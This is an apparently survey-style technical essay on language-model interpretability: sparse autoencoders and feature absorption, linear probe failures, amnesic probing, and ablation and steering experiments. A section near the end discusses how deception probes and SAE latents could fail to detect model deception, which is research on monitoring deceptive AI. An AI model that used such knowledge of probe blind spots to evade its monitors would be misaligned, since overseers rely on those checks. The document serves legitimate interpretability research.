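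At layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the best latent for S has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of positives that a classifier catches). A latent that never fired on a wrong word would score 0.81 if it caught 68% of the S words. The best S latent does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent fires instead, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

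The "short" latent also carries the missing information about the letter. Its decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe's weights, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the activation as the main latent would. Chanin and colleagues call it feature absorption when a specific latent takes over the direction of a general one, which then fails to fire.

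The cosine alone would be weak evidence. In the earlier example with five harmful topics, each topic's direction has a cosine of 0.45 with a probe that adds them up, although the model has no variable for harm. So Chanin and colleagues also tested what the model relies on, by ablating latents on the word "short" and measuring how strongly the model favoured the correct letter over the others. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of that latent that lies along the probe's weights and ablated what was left, the effect disappeared.

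The cosine is only 0.12, so removing that part leaves more than 99% of the latent's length. If later layers worked out the letter from the identity of the word, they should have been able to use what remained, and ablating the remainder should still have had an effect. Instead, the model seems to spell "short" using the same direction that the probe found for S words in general.

This is hard to explain with a dataset cue, because a pattern peculiar to the probe's training data wouldn't be expected to control which letter the model writes. A sum of separate word features doesn't fit well either, because the model would then need the part of the latent that turned out not to matter. The best explanation is a scattered concept, in which the model has a variable for "starts with S" and the dictionary divides it between a general latent and latents for particular words.

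The projection test covers a single word, but Chanin and colleagues also measured absorption across many words. They counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents activated and one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found such words for every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

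The count also requires the absorbing latent to have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. About one random direction in nine would meet this requirement in Gemma 2 2B, so the ablation condition matters more. The count misses some absorption, for instance when several latents share the missing direction or the main latent fires weakly. The count stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer.

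Absorption is harder to detect than ordinary feature splitting, in which a few narrower latents replace a general one. For example, one layer 0 dictionary has separate latents for words that start with a lower-case l and words that start with a capital L. A k-sparse probe for the letter clearly improves when it uses two latents instead of one, so the split is easy to find.

With absorption, a k-sparse probe may improve too gradually to notice as latents are added. Suppose the main latent fires on 80% of S words and on no others, and the remaining 20% consists of a hundred equally common words, each with its own latent. The main latent has an AUROC of 0.9, and each extra latent adds only 0.001. A k-sparse probe with 15 latents reaches 0.914, while a dense probe could reach 1. The curve seems to level off well below the dense probe, as it would if the dictionary lacked the concept, even though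 the dictionary's latents together cover every S word.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations made from four features, whose directions in a 50-dimensional space were perpendicular to each other. One feature was present in 25% of the examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

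They then made one change, so that the first rare feature could appear only together with the common one, just as "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE still recovered the two independent features. But the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent wrote both features' directions.

The reason follows from the training objective. Let $p$ be the direction of the common (parent) feature and $c$ that of the rare (child) feature, both of length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with these encoder rows and decoder columns, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

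$$e_p = p - \delta c, \qquad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \qquad d_c = c + \delta p.$$

If both features are present, the activation is $p + c$. The parent latent then has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the same is true when only the parent is present. The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. If the penalty charges for the total size of the entries, its average is proportional to

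$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent only}).$$

In the toy model this is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20$, which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, so nothing in the objective favours the solution without absorption, and training the SAE for longer would not help.

In the proof, the child's decoder column can grow to length $\sqrt{2}$. Many SAEs keep every column at length 1, and in those the child latent has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1. That is less than the total of 2 without absorption, so absorption still lowers the penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, as in Gemma Scope, the count drops from two to one only at full absorption.

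In this toy model, a dense probe with weights $p$ outputs 1 when the parent feature is present and 0 otherwise, so its AUROC is 1. The probe detects a real variable that the dictionary represents incorrectly.

Partial absorption can occur even when the child feature doesn't always imply the parent. When the child appeared without the parent in 5% of cases, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. Varying the parent's strength also produced partial absorption. With both features present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 in one example and didn't fire at all in another where the parent was weaker.

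A dictionary can also keep the general feature and lose the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is specific to the child and $\alpha$ is the strength of the specific part. If $k$ children are present, a dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly with $k$ latents. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. With a price of $\lambda$ per active latent, the parent alone is cheaper when

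$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.375 with three. With one child present, both dictionaries need one latent, so the dictionary of children is always better. Above the threshold, the activation still contains $r_i$, and a dense probe could use it to detect apples, but the dictionary would have no latent for them, so apples would be a missing concept. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

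In 12 of 16 settings, SAEs trained on artificial data switched from children to parent roughly where the formula predicts. A further test, in the small language model Pythia 160M, compared the formula's predicted ordering of word families with a measure of how parent and child directions line up in the dictionary. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both with the predicted sign. The Pythia evidence is less direct because this measure was developed after the preregistered one turned out to depend heavily on family size.

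Different training objectives may reduce splitting and absorption. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) attributes both to sparsity penalties applied to one activation at a time, and reports that encouraging consistency across examples significantly reduces both without making reconstruction worse.

### Sentences with four known labels

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate their 382,459 training sentences. To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, they included more sentences that had both. They ran Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B on the sentences and scored each SAE by the highest correlation between a concept's label and any single latent. Their dense probes beat SAEs even when concepts were strongly correlated.

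Little of this gap came from lost information. A classifier using all the latents predicted the concepts almost perfectly, so a search for the single best latent understates what these dictionaries contain. One SAE design's scores stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated. It is trained on the differences between paired sentences in which concepts change, so it needs more informative training data than an ordinary SAE.

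The grammar determines the labels but not the variables the model uses. A concept typically needed about ten latents, so this result is consistent with either combined features or a single concept scattered across latents. Chanin and colleagues could conclude more about the letter S because they traced the probe's direction to the model's answer.

Mueller and colleagues also tried steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value and observing what changes. They raised each concept's best latent to five times its highest normal value, then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the shift in every concept. The intended concept shifted in the expected direction, but others shifted too. For the basic SAE design on Gemma, with a correlation of 0.1, the average effect on the intended concept was a quarter of the combined effect on the others. The ratio was 0.45 for another design,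 which keeps a fixed number of latents active.

Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from latents interfering with each other. A latent can evidently predict one concept and still influence several. The size of the side effects is less certain, because steering latents to five times their normal maximum is an extreme intervention, and the probes that measured the shifts may have responded partly to things other than their target concepts.

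### Linear concepts that a linear probe cannot read

The dense probe was more reliable in these cases, but it can fail under superposition, the crowding of concepts that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, even when each concept has its own direction.

Suppose a model represents three features as directions in two dimensions: sarcasm as $(1, 0)$, complaints as $(0.6, 0.8)$ and questions as $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Each feature is either present or absent, and the activation is the sum of the directions of those present. The probe's training data contain every combination below except the last.

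| Features present | Activation | Sarcastic? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| Complaint | (0.6, 0.8) | No |
| Question | (−0.6, 0.8) | No |
| Complaint and question | (0, 1.6) | No |
| Sarcasm | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Sarcasm and complaint | (1.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| Sarcasm and question (new) | (0.4, 0.8) | Yes |

A probe that reads only the first coordinate separates the training examples perfectly. Sarcastic examples score at least 1 and the rest at most 0.6. But a sarcastic question outside the training set scores 0.4, less than a sincere complaint.

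No other linear probe can fix this. The activation for a sarcastic question lies five sixths of the way along the straight line from the activation for a question to the activation for a complaint. Its score is therefore always a weighted average of their scores, so a probe that classifies both as sincere must also classify the sarcastic question as sincere. A nonlinear rule could classify it correctly, because no other combination of features in the table produces $(0.4, 0.8)$.

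Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They gave each concept a strength between 0 and 1, kept only a few concepts active at a time, and mixed them into a vector with fewer dimensions than there were concepts. The label was whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. In training, the first concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in testing it appeared with concepts from the other half.

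With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right on about 83% of the new combinations, compared with 92% for sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary. With more concepts, sparse coding did worse than the linear probes because it could no longer learn a good dictionary. Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached about 97% at every size up to 10,000 concepts, so the activations still contained the information. Classifiers on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on the activations.

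The cause of the SAEs' failure is less clear, because two versions of the paper explain it differently. The abstract that Barin-Pacela and colleagues published in the conference proceedings attributes the failure to the SAE's one-step encoder. It reports that solving for the latents separately on each example helps substantially, even with the SAE's own dictionary. A later version reports that this does not close the gap and that the dictionary's directions are substantially wrong. If the later version is right, replacing the encoder won't make up for a dictionary that lacks the concept's direction.

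These results also matter for out-of-distribution tests, because a probe may fail on new combinations of concepts even though the model still represents the probed concept linearly. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general variable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't test this on real text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts.

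### Benchmarks with thousands of planted features

Toy models with a handful of features may be too simple to predict how SAEs behave on a language model. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so most features can't have their own latent.

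Dense probes for the 4,096 most common features had a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, even though each latent was scored against the feature whose direction it fitted best.

Linear probes do much better here than in the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, partly because the activations are less crowded. *SynthSAEBench* has about one active feature for every 23 dimensions, while one of their main experiments had one for every five. The planted features also have typical strengths of 4 to 5 when active, so they are easy to tell from absent ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked whether a strength was above or below 0.5, which makes a concept at 0.45 a negative example. *SynthSAEBench* also doesn't test the probes on combinations withheld from training.

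The SAE's design alone can cause a null result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the four designs that mostly missed rare features on an easier problem, with 3,200 equally common features. A design that fixes the number of active latents per example recovered 99.9% of them. A close variant, which fixes only the average number across a batch of examples, recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Both SAEs had the right number of latents and the right average sparsity.

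Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* to test whether k-sparse probing distinguishes good dictionaries from bad ones. For almost all of the 35 SAEs, probes with 16 latents detected individual planted features with more than 99% accuracy, but the average cosine between a latent's direction and its matching feature ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A k-sparse probe can therefore be very accurate even when the dictionary's directions differ substantially from those of the true features.

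K-sparse probing uses only the values of the latents, not the directions they write. Chanin showed this on a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling the decoder columns, so that each latent wrote some other latent's direction. Sparse probing accuracy was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the score for how well language models could describe the latents did not change. A match found by either method shows when a latent fires, but the latent may still write the wrong direction.

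Chanin also made labels from two or three planted features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both present", to imitate human concepts that don't correspond to a single model feature. The table shows the rank correlation between k-sparse accuracy and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true features.

| Label | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
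| Two or three features combined | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The score tracks dictionary quality better for single features when $k$, the number of latents, is one or four, and better for combinations when $k$ is 16. To choose $k$ well, a researcher would need to know whether the label corresponds to one of the model's variables or to several, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

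### From letters to deception

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when a latent has to track a behaviour such as deception reliably. Judging by their toy model, a deception latent might fail when a model has both a general variable for deception and a more specific one that implies it, such as one for hiding insider trading. A sparse dictionary would then tend to absorb deception into the insider-trading latent. The general latent would not fire in those cases, and a dense probe that classified them as deception would be correct.

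These experiments are a reason to take the scattered explanation seriously for deception, but that explanation assumes the model has a general deception variable that is scattered across specific latents. Researchers built a general variable into the toy model, and found one in the spelling study by tracing its effect on the model's answers. If a language model has only separate features for different kinds of deception, a similar set of specific latents would describe it correctly.

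Experiments with planted features are better evidence that SAEs can fail than of how often they fail. *SynthSAEBench* makes every feature a straight direction, the case SAEs are designed for, so there is little reason to expect an SAE design that fails there to succeed on a language model. But nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If real models store far fewer, this overlap could make the benchmark harder than the real problem. The benchmark could also be easier in other ways, because some concepts may not be straight directions.

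The spelling method is also hard to transfer because it relies on the dense probe to track the concept accurately. That is reasonable for first letters, where the labels are exact and the model's answer provides a separate check. But the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues studied depended heavily on the wording of the instructions in their training data. If such a probe detects an instruction to lie, a latent for that instruction will have a high cosine similarity with the probe. Ablating the latent may well change what the model says, and the effect may vanish once the probe's direction is removed. The latent would then pass every step of the absorption test without carrying any information about deception beyond the instruction.

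## Interventions: whether the model uses what the probe reads

Input edits show what makes a probe's score change, but not whether any later layer of the model depends on the quantity the probe computes. To find out, researchers change the activation partway through the model's computation, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes. This tests the strongest of the three senses of "represents", in which the model uses the variable. Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of test when they ablated the "short" latent.

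The usual intervention is ablation. For a direction $w$ of length 1, it replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (w^\top x)\,w,$$

which gives every input the same probe score. Steering instead adds a multiple of $w$, to push the score up or down. The results can be hard to interpret because an ablation may remove more than the concept, or leave some of it behind.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. Their method has four steps:

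1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, on the activations at one layer.
2. Delete the directions that the probe reads from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the stripped activations and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

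Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection. Since deleting any directions can do damage, the researchers also deleted an equal number of random ones. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 numbers. Accuracies are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
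|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for 12 parts of speech is the easiest to interpret, because deleting the property hurt word prediction a lot and deleting random directions hurt it little. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, since deleting 738 random directions did almost as much harm as deleting the labels. For phrase boundaries, the probes did far better than guessing, which is 59% accurate, yet removing the information didn't hurt word prediction at all.

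Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer even when the rest of the model doesn't need it for the task.

That finding depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see each word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the words, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but there was none when the words were visible. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech in this setting lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

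Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can evidently recompute much of the property from the information that remains.

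### When an ablation removes the wrong feature

Kumar and colleagues' lemma about wide margins has an awkward consequence for this method. If a probe gives weight to a nuisance, deleting the probe's direction also deletes part of the nuisance. Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues makes this precise, under the lemma's assumptions:

- If the probe reads both the concept and other features, the first deletion mixes them together, and later deletions can't undo the damage.
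- If the probe happens to read only other features, the first deletion damages them and leaves the concept untouched.
- Each further deletion shrinks the activation, provided that the new probe's direction isn't already gone and the activation has some component along it. Enough deletions can reduce the activation to zero.

The four training examples from the wide-margin section show how this can mislead. Suppose the first number in each example represents sarcasm and the second represents exclamation marks. The maximum-margin "sarcasm" probe weighted them equally. Now suppose the model must detect whether a sentence has an exclamation mark, and the model uses only the sign of the second number to do so.

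| Activation (sarcasm, exclamation mark) | After deleting the probe's direction | What the model reads, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1, then 0 |
| (3, −1) | (2, −2) | −1, then −2 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1, then 0 |
| (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1, then 2 |

The model never used sarcasm, but it can no longer answer for two of the four sentences. A researcher who saw accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that the model needs sarcasm to detect exclamation marks. The comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a random direction in a wide activation would barely overlap with punctuation. A second probe could still partly predict sarcasm from the remaining activations, so the procedure would continue and delete everything.

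In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that deleting a concept did more damage when the concept was more correlated with the main task. If a classifier didn't already use the concept, the deletions either made it less accurate or made it start using the concept. Elazar and colleagues had warned that their own probes might rely on features that merely correlate with the label.

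Refined directions don't necessarily avoid the problem, because two concepts may be entangled in the model itself. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and plausible if its conclusion is easy to believe. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports that language models represent both concepts linearly, in closely aligned directions, and that steering along either direction changed the models' judgements of the other concept. So if a "validity" intervention changes an answer, the model may have been using plausibility. Klein cites another study of logical validity, *When Decodability Is Not Enough* by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), among the evidence that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what the model uses.

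Steering a dictionary latent can have similar side effects. Mueller and colleagues found that raising the latent for one concept also shifted other concepts.

### When an ablation leaves a copy behind

Many researchers test whether a model uses a concept by deleting only the probe's direction. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the concept, and no drop as evidence that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows. Suppose the activation contains an answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the activation still contains the answer, while a model that reads the second copy is just as accurate as before despite depending on the answer completely.

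A simple check is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang did this with small transformers and recurrent networks on three tasks: whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (parity), the running result of a series of permutations, and how deeply a bracket is nested. The new probe was as good as the old one in every case checked. In one transformer, for example, ablating the probe's direction for bracket depth reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

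On parity and permutations, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then deleted more directions, one after another, until probes failed or 100 of the 128 were gone. This removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

These large losses were almost inevitable, because the probed variable was the answer the model had to give and the ablated layer was usually the last one before the output. In one run of the Mamba architecture, however, the model still solved the parity task after 23 deletions, even though a new probe was right only 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Since this was the last layer, the answer must still have been present there in a form that the linear probes missed.

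Larger models were harder to test. In fine-tuned versions of Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, deleting 256 of 768 directions removed 71% and 89%, respectively, of the accuracy above chance on parity, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. But across the tests of pretrained models, the deletions made probes fail in only four of 16 cases, so most of these ablations were incomplete.

Jiang's results support deleting more directions, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem shows why doing so can damage other features. Retraining the probe after the ablation shows whether the concept is still decodable. Probes for related attributes, trained before the ablation, can show whether it damaged those attributes.

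### A truth probe divided into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary to examine which parts of a probe affect a model's answers. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B 1,600 factual statements, both affirmative and negated, and told it to give the wrong answer to each, "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction $t_G$ that Bürger and colleagues had found by balancing the two kinds of statement. On these prompts, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

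The researchers then ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 in two ways:

- Alignment with the probe: the size of $w^\top d_i$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes.
- Effect on the answer: the average size of $\partial M / \partial f_i$, where $f_i$ is the latent's value and $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". This estimates how much a small change in the latent would move the answer.

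Only 12 of the 100 latents closest to the probe were also among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive, though chance alone would give 0.6. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% at the other cutoffs tested.

To test the latents directly, they subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the activation for a set of latents and let the model answer. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such latents flipped 27%. Removing 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random latents flipped 1%.

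An ablation that made the model write nonsense could also change which of the two answers scored higher, so the researchers checked coherence, the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False". It was 100% for every set. The size of the change didn't explain why some sets flipped more answers than others either. The 16 shared latents made up 5.7% of the activation's length, while the 16 latents best aligned with the probe made up 13.9%, yet ablating them flipped fewer answers.

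The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, the probe-only set 8.5%, and random latents 1.0%.

On 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rate of flipping also differed, at 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the latents carrying evidence of truth, so that removing them makes "True" less likely.

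The accuracy figures fit a signal for truth somewhat better than a general preference for the word "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements, although less than half of the model's "True" answers were about true statements. But the model had been told to answer wrongly, so it may have been least certain when it called a true statement "True". Any push towards "False" would then have flipped those answers first.

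The paper's title suggests a wider gap between probe and model than its results do. Ablating the whole direction $t_G$ flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe's direction did affect behaviour, but choosing latents by their angle to it worked badly. A latent contributes $f_i\,w^\top d_i$ to the probe's score, so a well-aligned latent that rarely fires contributes almost nothing. When the researchers also took firing into account, 16 latents flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as the whole direction. Only three of these were among the 16 best-aligned latents.

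Searching a dictionary for the latent closest in direction to the probe could therefore miss the latents that account for most of the effect. The result also suggests that this dictionary contained much of the truth information that influenced the answers, spread across multiple latents. This fits either a scattered concept or combined features.

Not every probe gives a stable list of latents to examine. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes, all of which were at least 98% accurate on the training data. They listed the 30 most important latents for a probe with no weight penalty and for one with a strong penalty. Only 7% of the latents on either list were on both, so they left these probes out of the main experiment. That experiment covers one model, one layer and one dictionary, so the flip rates may be quite different elsewhere.

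### When an intervention changes nothing

Ablating a sarcasm direction while the model counts the words in a sentence probably won't change the count, even if the direction tracks sarcasm perfectly. A model can represent something that it doesn't need for the task, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the probe has found a dataset cue.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in a Gemma model that distinguishes earlier gains and losses that are final from those that are only on paper. This difference can affect people's willingness to take risks. The direction also worked on prompts outside the probe's training data, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's risky choices. The models in the study didn't show the human pattern in their choices even without steering, so there may have been little for the direction to control. The paper proposes treating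 causal control as a necessary condition for claims about mechanism. This is sensible for explaining how a model makes a choice, but a model could track the difference without basing this choice on it.

An intervention may also fail because it is at the wrong layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes could predict the expertise of a model's conversation partner from early layers, but interventions affected the output only in later layers. Jiang found the reverse order for bracket depth in Pythia 160M, where the probe was most accurate at layer 11 but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7. The layer with the best probe is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene, and a null result at one layer doesn't rule out an effect at another.

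*Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models with up to 12 billion parameters through training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, long before the models' outputs reliably reflected the answer. Interventions had almost no positive effect throughout, even after the outputs had improved. Either the improved models produced their answers without using what the probe read, or the interventions missed what the models did use.

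Researchers can make a null result more convincing by checking that the intervention could have worked. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swapped parts of the activations between closely matched inputs and found no effect on the answers above 0.0206, although probes could decode the information. Two further tests checked whether the edits were too small, or the later layers too unresponsive, to produce an effect. The information reached the model's final scores for its possible answers but rarely changed which answer came out, so counting changed answers alone would have missed most of its influence.

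A null result from steering can also support the view that a probe reads a dataset cue, if other evidence points the same way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) studied directions that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning. Steering along them was not significantly better than steering in random directions ($p = 0.286$). That result alone would also fit a model that represents the kind of reasoning but doesn't use the representation. The case for a cue is stronger because two separate analyses linked the directions to the format of the tasks.

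A positive result doesn't rule out a cue such as punctuation or formatting either, because models use those too. The direction of the change in output also matters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigated a stage of training at which a small model did worse than chance on prompts with repeated names. A linear direction showed whether a name had appeared before, which made it a plausible cause of the errors. Removing it made the model's performance worse, so the direction did affect the output but wasn't the cause of the errors.

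### Harding's criteria and the truth probe

Harding proposed three criteria for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation), partly in response to problems like these, and turned each into a test. The truth probe is a useful case for these tests because its success is unusually well documented.

The information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property on held-out data. The truth probe has an AUROC of 0.98, so it meets this criterion, as almost any successful dense probe would.

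The use criterion requires an intervention that makes the information less available and thereby makes the model worse at its task. Harding sets two conditions on the intervention. First, predictions must become less certain for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers read the property, so that no second copy of the information is left behind. Second, probes for other properties must give roughly the same predictions as before, which rules out the kind of damage Kumar and colleagues describe. The 18.1% of answers that flipped are evidence of use only to the extent that ablating $t_G$ met both conditions. To test this, a researcher would have to retrain the truth probe after the ablation and check probes for other properties, such as whether a statement sounds plausible.

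It's also unclear what counts as doing worse in this experiment. The model was instructed to answer wrongly. Removing the 16 shared latents lowered its factual accuracy, so it followed its instructions more often. Whether the latents help depends on whether the task is to tell the truth or to lie. *Representation in large language models* objects to building the task into the criteria for representation, because claims about what a model represents then become much less general.

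Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the activation seems to mark "waltzes" as a verb. If changing only that mark to a noun makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, then the activation had misrepresented the word. The same test could separate the truth probe's errors from the model's. When the probe classifies a false statement as true, a researcher could move the activation to the false side. If that corrected the model's wrong answer, the error would have been in the model's representation. If nothing changed, the probe might have misread the activation. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations don't test this because they removed the truth signal without correcting it.

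Not everyone requires all three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes counterparts of the information and use criteria but considers misrepresentation redundant for its account of belief. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, describes a weaker notion that requires only that information be in a usable format. If "usable" means linearly decodable, a dense probe provides most of the evidence needed, and the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. But the paper also notes that information would have no role in explaining behaviour if no other part of the system could access it.

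Harding also accepts that when two properties are too closely correlated for any intervention to separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activation represents. Combined features create a similar difficulty. In the earlier example with five harmful topics, any intervention that hides a prompt's harmfulness also changes what the topic probes detect. Researchers can't complete the test unless they allow those changes, and then they may conclude that the model uses harm even though it represents only the five topics.

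Ablating a single direction can help distinguish a model that checks each harmful topic separately from one that uses their total, although it is a limited test of whether the model needs the information. Suppose each of five topics has its own perpendicular direction, and the probe weights all five equally. Ablating the probe's direction on a weapons prompt lowers the weapons reading from 1 to 0.8 and the other four from 0 to −0.2, so the total falls to 0. A model that refuses when any single topic is above 0.5 will still refuse, but one that refuses when the total is above 0.5 will stop refusing. Because a later layer of the second model uses the total as a unit, that model does have a variable for harm in general, but it computes this variable only after the layer where the researcher searched the dictionary.
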